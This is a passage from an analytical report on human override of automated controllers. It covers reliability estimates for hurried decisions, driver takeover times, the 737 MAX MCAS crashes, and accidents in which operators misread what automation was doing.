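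The earlier inequality also applies here, with the procedure in place of the controller. Suppose the procedure fits 95% of emergencies, and a crew free to use its own judgement departs from it in 80% of the emergencies it doesn't fit. In 1,000 emergencies, the procedure doesn't fit 50, and the crew makes 40 useful departures. If a needless departure does as much harm as a useful one prevents, the freedom to depart is worthwhile only if the crew departs needlessly in fewer than 40 of the other 950 emergencies, or about 4%.

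Roth and colleagues' study gives some idea of how well crews with training cope when a procedure doesn't fit the emergency, but little idea of how often they depart from one that does. A follow-up could measure both. Researchers would give crews a mixture of emergencies, only some of which the procedures fully cover, and tell half of the crews, chosen at random, to follow the procedures strictly. If those crews did better across a realistic mixture, the case for strict compliance would be strong. If they did better only when the procedure fitted and much worse when it didn't, the case would depend on how often procedures fail to fit, and only records from working plants can show that.

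## What time pressure does to the decision to override

Operators who doubt a procedure or a controller need time to check. In 1985, the Davis-Besse crew thought they had about 30 minutes before the core would begin to uncover, but a driver whose car steers towards a motorcyclist may have two or three seconds.

Time pressure can worsen the decision to override in two ways. Operators may run out of time before they correct a real failure, which lowers h in the earlier inequality. Or they may act on too little evidence and override a controller that was right, which raises f. Researchers have studied the first problem much more than the second.

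### Estimating failure from the minutes available

Engineers who assess reactors needed figures for hurried decisions long before anyone had good measurements. They get them from human reliability analysis, which estimates how much human error adds to the risk of an accident. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), a course for the NRC, lists available time, training and the quality of procedures among the "performance shaping factors" that raise or lower the probability of human error.

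Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories developed the best-known early method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst breaks a job into small steps, looks up an error probability for each step and combines them. Swain and Guttmann (1980) published a draft set of tables in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, covering errors such as misreading a meter or leaving a valve out of a written sequence. In the final edition of August 1983, they added estimates of the probability that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event within a certain number of minutes of the first clear signal. These estimates depend mainly on how much time has passed.

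Analysts start with the screening model, a deliberately pessimistic version, to find out which errors could matter. They then apply the nominal model to those errors.

| Minutes after the first clear signal | Chance of no correct diagnosis, screening model | Chance of no correct diagnosis, nominal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
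| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.01% | 0.001% |

In the earlier invented example of a reactor fault, operators had 17 minutes left after the alarm and equipment delays. They needed three of those minutes to work the controls, which left 14 for diagnosis. The nominal model's estimated failure rate for diagnosis in that time is roughly 3% or 4%.

These figures cover only diagnosis by a trained crew. The analyst has to add the chance that operators understand the problem but press the wrong button. The figures are also very uncertain. When the crew has ten minutes, the handbook's bounds are a factor of ten either side of the estimate, so the true value could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

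Expert estimates had also changed greatly in a few years. In 1975 a US government study of reactor risk, WASH-1400, estimated that an operator had about a 90% chance of failing to act correctly five minutes into a very stressful accident, and a 10% chance after half an hour. The nominal model's figure for half an hour is 0.1%. The two are not strictly comparable, because the 1975 figures assumed extreme stress and covered the action as well as the diagnosis, but choosing one over the other could change the estimated risk a hundredfold.

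WASH-1400 also had a rule for people who make a mistake under severe time pressure and then try to correct it. The rule doubles their chance of error after each failed attempt, so someone who starts at 10% goes to 20%, 40% and 80%, and after that is certain to fail. This was another judgement, but it describes a plausible way for a small mistake to grow into a serious one.

### Combining time pressure with other conditions

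A person short of time often also faces something unfamiliar. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British human factors specialist Jeremy Williams introduced in the mid-1980s, lets an analyst combine such conditions.

The analyst first chooses the type of task from a short list, in which each type has a nominal error probability. The next step is to choose the conditions that make an error more likely. Each condition has a published multiplier, which is the most it could raise the probability. Because a condition is rarely present at full strength, the analyst also judges what share of its effect applies, from 0 to 1. The estimate is then

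**error probability = nominal probability × [(multiplier − 1) × share + 1] × …**

with one bracket for each condition. A share of 0 makes the bracket equal to 1, so the condition has no effect. A share of 1 applies the whole multiplier.

Suppose an operator has to return a system to its normal state by following a procedure, with some checking. The nominal error probability for this type of task is 0.003. This operator is inexperienced, has not faced the situation before and has little time to catch mistakes.

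| Condition | Multiplier | Share | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation | 17 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Inexperience | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The normal error rate of three in a thousand rises to 0.003 × 9 × 6 × 3 = 0.486, so people now get the job wrong about half the time.

The 49% depends heavily on the two shares of 0.5, which are guesses. Setting both to 0.3 would give 21%, and setting both to 0.7 would give 88%.

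Multiplying the brackets also assumes that the conditions act independently, which they often don't. An unfamiliar situation takes longer to understand, so unfamiliarity may cause part of the time shortage, and inexperienced operators are more likely to find a situation unfamiliar. If the analyst decided that unfamiliarity already covered the inexperience, the estimate would drop to 16%. Setting every share to 1 gives 0.003 × 17 × 11 × 3, or about 1.68, but a probability can't be greater than 1. Analysts cap the answer, but the need for a cap shows that the formula describes poorly how these conditions combine.

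HEART is more useful for comparing remedies. Giving the operator enough time removes the factor of 6 and cuts the estimate from 49% to about 8%, while removing inexperience cuts it only to 16%. A wrong nominal probability would not change that comparison, although wrong multipliers or shares could.

### Checking the estimates against real crews

In the 1990s Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 assessors to use HEART, THERP or a third method to estimate error rates that the researchers already knew from data. About 70% of the estimates came within a factor of ten of the right answer. That may be good enough to rank the dangers in a plant, but the true rate behind an estimate of 5% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%, too wide a range for deciding whether an override does more good than harm.

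Swain (1987), in *Accident Sequence Evaluation Program*, produced a shorter version of the handbook's procedure. Gore, Dukelow and colleagues (1995), in *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, checked its estimates for actions that follow a diagnosis against the results of simulator examinations. They did not test the table of minutes, so their work cannot confirm it.

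A later international study compared predictions from about a dozen methods with the performance of licensed crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway. The crews dealt with a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater. The methods often gave widely different predictions for the same task, and a follow-up study in the United States found large differences between analysts who used the same method.

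Newer methods still rely on expert judgement. In ATHEANA, experts discuss the situation, estimate the probability of failure separately, and then try to agree on a figure. Boring and Gertman give the scale they use, in which "likely" to fail means about 50% and "unlikely" means about 1%. The NRC's later IDHEAS method treats the time a crew needs as uncertain, which is more realistic than a fixed number of minutes, but a panel of experts still supplies the error probabilities.

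Boring and Gertman describe another approach, a set of decision trees for examining how hurry affects people's attention. In one tree, the chance that operators overlook an important reading ranges from negligible to 3%. Designers can at least see from it what to change, because the chance depends on how busy operators are, whether they have to check the reading once or keep watching it, whether it is on the front panel, and whether an alarm marks it.

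The figures for different numbers of minutes available estimate how often a crew will fail to diagnose a real event. They therefore help to estimate h but not f, the rate of false overrides.

### How long drivers take to respond

Research on cars offers many more measurements, over much shorter times. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles about cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. They distinguish the takeover time (how long the driver needs) from the time budget (how long the car allows).

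Takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%. Putting hands back on the wheel does not count, because people do that almost by reflex and take about the same time in very different situations.

In one analysis in the review, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from the literature, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another, Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. They warn that simulators and real cars can give quite different results. The people in the real cars may also have been quicker because test drivers expect to intervene.

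Some of the simulator results show what slows people down:

| Drivers and situation | Average takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Younger drivers, urgent, light traffic, nothing else to do | 2.58 seconds | 0.97 |
| Younger drivers, urgent, heavy traffic, nothing else to do | 3.52 seconds | 1.17 |
| Younger drivers, urgent, heavy traffic, phone conversation | 3.66 seconds | 1.24 |
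| Younger drivers, not urgent, light traffic, reading | 3.61 seconds | 1.79 |
| Older drivers, not urgent, light traffic, reading | 4.33 seconds | 1.84 |

The first three rows come from one study, in which heavy traffic added almost a second and the phone conversation added little more. That study found no significant difference between younger and older drivers, but older drivers were slower in the other study, which supplied the last two rows.

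A time budget equal to the average takeover time would be too short for many drivers, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Suppose that times for the phone conversation in heavy traffic have the average and spread in the table and follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with such a tail. About 43% of drivers would then not have begun to respond by the average time of 3.66 seconds. One driver in 20 would need more than about 6 seconds, and one in 100 more than about 7.5. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than 200 metres in 6 seconds.

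Giving drivers more time to take over helps, up to a point. Drivers with very little time respond quickly but tend to overreact, while those with more time respond more slowly and control the car better. Beyond that point, extra seconds bring little improvement, and a very early request may look like a false alarm, which is dangerous if the driver ignores it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer, though they accept that this needs more research. If the car underestimated how long a slow driver needs, it would give that driver too little time.

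These are all responses to a request. When a driver overrides a car unprompted, the time spent noticing the problem comes on top.

### Reacting quickly and deciding well

A driver who turns the wheel within one second has a short takeover time, whether or not turning was a good idea. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, tried to measure the quality of the decision. In their driving simulator, an automated car made suggestions about routes, overtaking and avoiding a collision, and the driver decided what to do. The suggestions were sometimes wrong, and drivers learned beforehand how accurate the car was.

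To measure how much each outcome mattered to people, Zhang and colleagues asked 315 people to rate the possible gains and losses on a 21-point scale. A choice's expected value is its gain or loss if the car is right, multiplied by the car's accuracy, plus its gain or loss if the car is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. To judge the decisions, the researchers compared the value that drivers achieved with the highest possible value.

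Invented ratings from −10 to +10 show how this works. The car suggests driving on, and the driver can either do so or swerve to avoid a possible collision.

| Driver's choice | Car is right (no danger) | Car is wrong (danger) | Expected value if the car is 95% accurate | Expected value if the car is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | +3 | −10 | +2.35 | −2.2 |
| Swerve | −2 | +10 | −1.4 | +2.8 |

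Drivers get the best result by following the more accurate car and overruling the less accurate one. In one experiment, 54 people who had more than 3.5 seconds to decide came close to the best achievable value. When researchers varied the time in another experiment, also with 54 people, drivers in a hurry tended to make one simple, cautious choice whatever the car suggested, such as always avoiding the collision.

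Drivers who always swerve overrule the car whether it is right or wrong, so both h and f in the earlier inequality are 100%. Their decisions therefore give no information about whether the car is right. Always swerving looks good only if one counts just the failures that drivers correct. If people respond this way under pressure, a designer could program the car to swerve whenever it detects a possible collision and get the same decision sooner.

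Swerving may still be the right decision, since a needless swerve on an empty road does little harm. The expected values also come from questionnaire answers, not real crashes. And 3.5 seconds was enough for a simple choice when a suggestion was offered, but a pilot who has to work out which of several instruments is wrong needs much longer. Decisions improved with voice alerts that became more urgent as a driver's choices moved away from the best ones, but only eight people took part.

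Time pressure could instead make people accept whatever the machine suggests, which might help if the machine is better at the task. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey looked for this benefit in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022). Their participants inspected X-ray images of luggage and had either 9 or 4.5 seconds for each. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid with either high or low reliability.

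In the first experiment, people saw the aid's advice before they inspected the image, and time pressure made them perform worse with or without the aid. In the second, they inspected the image before seeing the advice, and time pressure worsened performance only for those who worked without the aid. In both experiments the person made the final decision, and the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

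Luggage screening in a laboratory is very different from an emergency, and the participants had little reason to fear a mistake. Still, the second experiment suggests a simple precaution when people have to judge an automated recommendation quickly, which is to show them the evidence first.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a fault in the aircraft's automation. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, killing 157. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

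The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a sensor on either side showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. The pilot could stop or reverse this with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. To disable MCAS, the pilot had to use two cutout switches. These also disconnected the electric trim, so the pilot then had to move the stabiliser by hand.

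Boeing classified MCAS activating when it shouldn't as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In choosing this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, immediately counter the extra force on the control column, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches.

The term "immediate" came from FAA guidance, and the NTSB does not define it in seconds. A US House committee, which published its own investigation in 2020, reported an assumed response time of four seconds. It also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

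Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. In the real failures, the false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots are meant to respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but the danger was that MCAS was already lowering it. Each alert also had a different checklist.

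Three crews met this failure in service. The first was flying the same Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the crash.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air, accident flight | Ethiopian Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two angle-of-attack sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First response to MCAS | Countered it with electric trim | Countered it with electric trim | Partly countered it with electric trim |
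| Use of the cutout switches | Switched off, on and off again | None reported | Switched off, later apparently on again |
| Result | Flew on with manual trim and landed | Crashed | Crashed |

The crew on the previous flight countered several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, which in effect confirmed the cause, and he switched it off for good. The crew also worked through three checklists.

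This override was correct and probably saved the aircraft, but it was not immediate. The NTSB notes that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the control-feel system. The NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the automatic trimming, which the next crew most needed to know about.

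The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 had several minutes to respond. They countered MCAS twice, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have kept it inactive. After they retracted the flaps, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. They countered each activation until the last few. Each response was reasonable and helped keep the aircraft flying, but responding repeatedly took up attention the pilots needed to find the cause. Anyone judging only by the minutes available would have greatly overestimated the crew's chances.

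The Ethiopian crew had better information, because after the first crash the FAA had required Boeing's flight manual to describe the effects of a false sensor reading and to tell pilots to leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. The crew discussed the switches and used them. By then the stabiliser was already set nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had turned the system back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew lost the aircraft even though they had identified the right override, because the switches stopped MCAS but did not reverse the nose-down trim it had already applied.

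Boeing's safety assessment depended on nearly every crew solving the problem immediately, but even the crew that survived needed several activations to solve it. People who think the pilots were mainly at fault can still argue that, since one crew succeeded, a better-prepared crew might have done so on the other two flights. The NTSB report is much stronger evidence about Boeing's assumptions than about who flew well, because it relied on the preliminary accident reports and, as NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in the agency's announcement, did not analyse the pilots' actions.

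The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could set off, and to develop ways to test whether pilots respond as assumed. It also wanted cockpits to direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts sound together. It drew a parallel with Air France Flight 447, where French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew connect the problem with the right procedure.

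### When to wait, hold or automate

If the system can safely stay as it is for a while, a person deciding whether to override may do better to wait. Waiting is better when the reduction in the chance of a wrong decision, multiplied by the loss from a wrong decision, is greater than the harm done while waiting.

With the nominal diagnosis figures, a pause that extends the time from 10 to 20 minutes cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 1%. The pause is worthwhile if the loss it causes is less than 9% of the loss from a failure. Extending the time from 30 to 60 minutes cuts the chance of failure by only 0.09 of a percentage point, so even a delay that causes little loss may not be worthwhile. The exact numbers are not very reliable, but the first extra minutes are probably worth much more than later ones.

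Some systems have a safe hold that gives the operator minutes to decide whether to override. A lift can stop at a floor, and a car may be able to pull over. Other systems only appear to have one. A car that stops in a motorway lane can be hit from behind, and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but pilots can sometimes gain time by climbing or circling if the fault still allows it.

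Automatic action is better when the danger develops within seconds and the right response is nearly always the same. Pulling a diving F-16 away from the ground is one example. Avoiding a collision may be another, since hurried drivers in the simulator settled on one fixed response anyway. The NRC staff assumed in 1982 that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, far less often than a crew with ten minutes and a 10% chance of failing to diagnose the problem. This comparison is fair only if the automatic response does not rely on the same sensor or software that has gone wrong.

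A fast human decision still makes sense when a needless intervention does little harm. A factory worker who sees a robot arm swing towards a colleague should hit the emergency stop without waiting to diagnose the fault, because a false alarm only stops production for a few minutes. The feedwater buttons at Davis-Besse were unsuited to hurried use because pressing them by mistake could do much more harm.

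The hardest case is one where the controller itself is the danger, the system cannot stop, and the operator needs more time than there is. MCAS was such a controller, and Boeing's changes to its software reduced the need for pilots to react quickly. The revised software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It also moves the stabiliser only once for each high reading, and never so far that the pilot cannot hold the nose up with the control column. A crew with a broken sensor still gets confusing alerts, but MCAS no longer pushes the nose down while they work out what the alerts mean.

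## What happens when the person in control is untrained

The pilots who met false MCAS activations on the 737 MAX were qualified to fly the aircraft, but none had practised that failure. Other operators have had no training at all, or have trained on a different system and bring its habits with them. An employer is least likely to notice a gap like the pilots', where someone trained on the right system but the course left out the function or fault they now face, because the person's certificates are in order.

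### A boy at the controls of an airliner

On 22 March 1994, an Aeroflot Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong was cruising at 10,100 metres over Siberia. The captain was resting in the cabin. The relief captain left his seat without handing control to the co-pilot and let his two children take turns in it. The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994) reconstructs the next minutes almost second by second.

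For each child, the relief captain used the autopilot's heading dial to bank the aircraft left, turned the dial back, and returned the autopilot to its planned route. His 13-year-old daughter put almost no force on the control wheel, but his 15-year-old son asked if he could turn it, and his father agreed.

Pilots are supposed to switch off the autopilot before steering an A310 by hand. If someone pushes hard enough against the wheel while it is on, a clutch disconnects the autopilot from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. The manual listed the necessary force as 15–17 kg, but the investigators found that 11–13 kg was enough.

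| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17:54:39 | The son turns the wheel slightly to the left, and the autopilot compensates |
| 17:55:25–17:55:29 | The combined force on the two pilots' wheels reaches 11–13 kg, and the clutch releases the ailerons |
| 17:55:36 | The aircraft has rolled 20° to the right, and the son asks why it is turning |
| 17:55:49 | The bank reaches 45°, the operating limit |
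| 17:55:54 | The co-pilot begins to correct the roll at a bank of 63° |
| 17:56:41 | After a steep dive and a hard pull-up, the aircraft loses speed and enters a spin |
| 17:58:01 | The aircraft hits the ground, killing all 75 people on board |

No light or sound indicated that the clutch had released, and the display still showed the autopilot in its selected mode. The investigators concluded that the co-pilot was holding his own wheel at the time. He could have felt the change if he had been the only one holding a wheel, but he may have attributed it to the boy, who was holding the other one. The father was talking to his daughter. The roll began too slowly for anyone to feel, and when the pilots noticed the turn, they decided that the aircraft was entering a holding pattern.

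The autopilot had lost control of roll but was still holding altitude. A banked wing produces less upward lift, so the autopilot raised the nose to compensate, until the wings began to stall. The co-pilot should have disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down, but he did neither. The Russian Ministry of Transport noted that the airline's training included no drills for the clutch or for recovering from such an extreme position. The co-pilot's seat was also too far back for him to reach the pedals.

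The boy was untrained, and his father broke several rules by letting him steer. The boy helped to start the override without knowing it, and the two pilots did not notice it in time. They were qualified and had about 1,350 hours on the A310 between them, but they had not been trained on the override function. The investigators thought that the co-pilot could still have stopped the roll if he had acted soon after the bank reached 40°.

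### Sailors from another ship

On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was sailing towards Singapore through one of the world's busiest straits. The helmsman was controlling both the steering and the propellers' thrust, and the commanding officer ordered a second sailor to take over part of the work at the neighbouring console, the lee helm. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the crew meant to transfer only thrust control, but someone transferred steering as well.

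The helmsman of a US destroyer thought the ship had lost its steering when his wheel stopped working, but the steering still worked from the console beside him. The crew had also left the two throttles at different settings, which helped to turn the ship. Then a brief rudder command to port came from the emergency steering position at the stern. The destroyer swung into the path of a tanker, and the collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reports that the ships collided less than three minutes after the sudden turn.

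Several people on the McCain's watch were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which had a significantly different steering system. The Navy's investigation found that they had received no training on the McCain's equipment and had never qualified on it, according to Air Force Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch*.

The sailors' experience on another ship may have made the gap in their training harder to see. They knew how to steer a warship, and a supervisor could easily assume that they had only details left to learn. The design also contributed. The crew was steering in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against transferring control by accident. The NTSB recommended that destroyers use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, and that sailors show they can transfer steering and thrust between all the consoles before they stand watch.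 Investigators cannot say whether either change alone would have prevented the collision.

The McCain accident is better evidence about unfamiliar controls than about the decision to override automation, because the crew were not overruling an autopilot. An autopilot was central to an accident on a New Zealand ship seven years later.

### HMNZS Manawanui

On 5 October 2024, the navy survey ship HMNZS Manawanui was mapping uncharted water near a reef in Samoa. It steered with two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to push the ship in different directions. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* worked out from the voyage recorder that the ship was on autopilot from about 18:13, heading towards the reef at roughly 6 knots.

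At 18:14:47 the officer in charge tried to turn right, away from the reef. The autopilot was still on, so the thrusters did not respond to his controls and kept the ship on the same course. He added power, then tried to reverse the thrusters. By 18:17 he had selected full power, but both thrusters were still pushing forwards. The ship hit the reef about a minute later at 10.7 knots.

About ten minutes after the first impact, the voyage recorder picked up a discussion about taking the ship "out of auto". Someone disengaged the autopilot and the crew regained control of the thrusters, but the ship was already stuck. Everyone got off alive, but the ship burned, capsized and sank.

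The Manawanui's crew thought a thruster had failed, as the head of the navy explained in RNZ's *Manawanui sinking report released* (2024). The first step in the drill for a failed thruster was to switch off the autopilot, which would also have solved the real problem if they had done it in the first minute or two. The damage came partly from omitting a trained response, whereas at Three Mile Island a trained response caused the damage.

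The Court found large gaps in training:

- The officer in charge held the navy's endorsement for this ship, but had not completed the courses it required. The Court decided that he was not eligible for it.
- The officer supervising him had no endorsement and had not finished the thruster courses.
- The commanding officer had no endorsement either, although navy rules required one.
- The navy had no authoritative list of the training that officers needed for this ship.

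The supervisor was on the bridge throughout, but the Court thought he did not understand the ship well enough to supervise. The officer in charge was therefore unsupervised by the definition used earlier.

It is not clear from the record that a trained officer would have spotted the autopilot at once. An officer who had completed the thruster course and held a valid endorsement came to the bridge with the commanding officer about 40 seconds before the ship hit the reef. Another endorsed officer later took over the thruster controls, but the cause was not found until 18:27. They arrived in the middle of an emergency and heard that the thrusters were not responding, which may have led them to the same wrong explanation. Training might have helped most before the first failed turn, when the officer in charge could have connected the ship's behaviour with what he had just done.

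The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve contributing factors, starting with training and experience and including haste, poor planning and weak supervision. The Court deliberately avoided naming a single root cause.

### The condenser at Fukushima

The operators of Unit 1 at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were licensed for their reactor but lacked experience with one piece of emergency equipment, the isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes in a tank of cool water, turns back into water and flows down to the reactor by gravity. The condenser needs no pumps, but its valves have to be open. The Japanese government's investigation committee found that nobody on the shift had ever actually operated it.

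After the earthquake on 11 March 2011, the reactor shut down and the condenser started automatically. It cooled the reactor quickly, but the procedures limited cooling to 55°C an hour to protect the reactor vessel, so about ten minutes later the operators closed valves to stop it. They then switched one of its two halves on and off to keep the pressure steady. The operators had overridden a working safety system, but they were following procedure, and the override would probably have done no harm if the plant had kept its power.

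While the condenser was off, the tsunami cut the plant's electricity, including the batteries that powered the control room's instruments. The condenser's control circuits were designed to close its valves if the circuits lost power, in case a pipe had broken. So the valves that the operators had left open may also have closed, wholly or partly, and no indicator light could show it.

Staff checked the condenser's vents for steam, saw a little, and took it as a sign that the condenser was working. People who had watched it run would have expected much more steam. Emergency managers elsewhere on the site continued to believe for hours that the condenser was cooling the reactor.

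Shortly after 6 p.m. some indicator lights came back and showed that valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam, but it soon stopped. They feared that the tank had run out of water and closed a valve again. Inspectors later found plenty of water in the tank. This second shutdown is harder to defend than the first, though the operators had no written procedure for a total loss of power and instruments. It is unclear whether leaving the valve open would have saved the core, since the water level in the reactor had probably fallen below the top of the fuel by then.

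### Mistaken about who was in control

In all four accidents, people were wrong about what the equipment was doing before they made any decision about overriding it.

| Event | What people believed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroflot 593 | The autopilot was flying a holding pattern | The autopilot no longer controlled the roll |
| USS John S. McCain | The steering had failed | The steering was at the next console |
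| HMNZS Manawanui | A thruster had failed | The autopilot was holding the course |
| Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 | The condenser was cooling the reactor | Valves were closed and it was doing little or nothing |

The earlier inequality assumes that a person judges whether the controller is right, but these crews never made that judgement. On the Manawanui, the officer spent three minutes trying to steer against the autopilot without knowing it was on. If this is typical, training in how to find out what is in control would have helped these crews more than training in when to trust a controller.

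In October 1999 a train driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London, and the collision that followed killed 31 people. An automatic system sounded the same horn for caution and stop signals, and would brake the train unless the driver cancelled the warning. *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021) describes how the driver cancelled it out of habit after several caution signals in a row. He had passed his training two weeks earlier without ever meeting a red signal at that place.

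The person who made this false override had a new certificate. A certificate, like a robotaxi remote assistant's driving licence, proves only that its holder once met a standard someone else chose. At Ladbroke Grove, there was no official standard for training drivers.

### What experiments on training have found

Investigators cannot tell from an accident how much difference training would have made, because they never see the same event with a trained crew. Researchers can compare trained and untrained operators in experiments, though these seldom involve as much danger as an accident.

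Bainbridge's contrast between experienced and inexperienced process operators came from studies that Elwyn Edwards and Frank Lees collected in 1974. The contrast is good evidence that experienced operators control processes better, but it does not isolate the effect of training, because people who stay in a job for years may differ from newcomers in other ways.

In a 1982 experiment by Colleen Kessel and Christopher Wickens, people learned to detect faults in a simple control task, either by controlling it themselves or by watching an autopilot. Those who had controlled it by hand were later better at spotting faults while watching the autopilot. Practice at watching did not help people nearly as much when they had to take control. This fits the case of the Fukushima operators, who knew their condenser mostly from documents and indicator lights.

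Two experiments compared different kinds of training. In 1977 Andrew Shepherd and colleagues trained three groups to diagnose faults from a chemical plant's control panel. One group learned general rules for narrowing down a fault, one learned how the plant worked, and one learned neither. All three practised on the same faults, and the group that had learned the rules did best on new ones. In 1985 Nancy Morris and William Rouse gave people different combinations of operating procedures and theory before they ran a simulated plant. Those with procedures kept the plant steadier, but neither procedures nor theory made people better at diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

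These results are evidence against the common idea that operators who understand the theory will work out the rest, but they do not rule it out, because an hour or two of theory in a laboratory is different from years of study. The investigators of the 1985 loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse, for example, credited the crew's understanding of the plant.

### First-time users of automated cars

Most new owners of an automated car have had no training on it, even if they have been driving for years. Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues (2017) tested whether a short introduction helps, using 110 drivers in a simulator. One group read a description of the car's request to take over, one practised responding to it, one did both and one did neither. Preparation improved the first takeover but made less difference to the next. Drivers without preparation seem to catch up after one takeover, but in a real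 car that first takeover could happen in an emergency.

William Payre and colleagues (2016) compared simple with more elaborate practice among 69 drivers. Drivers who trusted the car more were slower to take control in an emergency after simple practice, but the researchers found no such link after elaborate practice. More elaborate practice may therefore keep trust from slowing drivers down, although finding no link in a group of about 35 is not strong evidence.

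Both experiments measured how drivers responded when the car needed intervention, but not how often they interfered when it was driving correctly. Training could easily make such interference more common. In an invented example, a controller is wrong on 100 of 10,000 occasions. Untrained people correct 50 of those errors and wrongly intervene 99 times. After a course teaches them to be more alert, they correct 80 errors but wrongly intervene 297 times.

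| | Errors corrected | False overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 50 | 99 |
| After the course | 80 | 297 |

The course adds 30 good overrides and 198 bad ones. It is worthwhile only if a good override prevents more than 6.6 times the loss that a bad one causes. An experiment that staged only controller failures would make the course look successful because it would miss the bad overrides.

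One experiment came close to a design that could measure both. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. The simulator logged when each person switched the valve from automatic to manual. The researchers also ranked the outcomes, from a safe plant to an imploded tank.

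However, the researchers varied the tools but not the training. Four groups of 23 worked with different combinations of alarm filtering, on-screen procedures and advice from an AI system. Something had failed in every scenario, so the logs cannot show whether people would leave a properly working controller alone. A follow-up could use the same plant and logging, train half of the volunteers on the automatic controls, and include runs in which the controller behaves oddly but correctly.

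### Strauch on automation, expertise and training

Barry Strauch, a former NTSB investigator, studied why operators were still making errors with automation that others had made 30 years before. *The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction* (Strauch, 2017) reviews accident reports, regulators' studies and research on how people become experts.

In his explanation, designers keep adding capabilities that operators don't need, with displays that can make it harder to see what the automation is doing. Operators then need more expertise, but training takes time and money, so courses end before they have acquired it. Companies leave them to learn the rest on the job, and many never do.

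Strauch calls this an interaction because the effect of each factor depends on the others. Cutting a day from a course might do little harm if the controller has one mode and an obvious off switch, but it could be disastrous if the controller has a dozen modes and one of them silently disconnects half of it. A company can therefore close the same gap by training people to handle the equipment or by simplifying the equipment.

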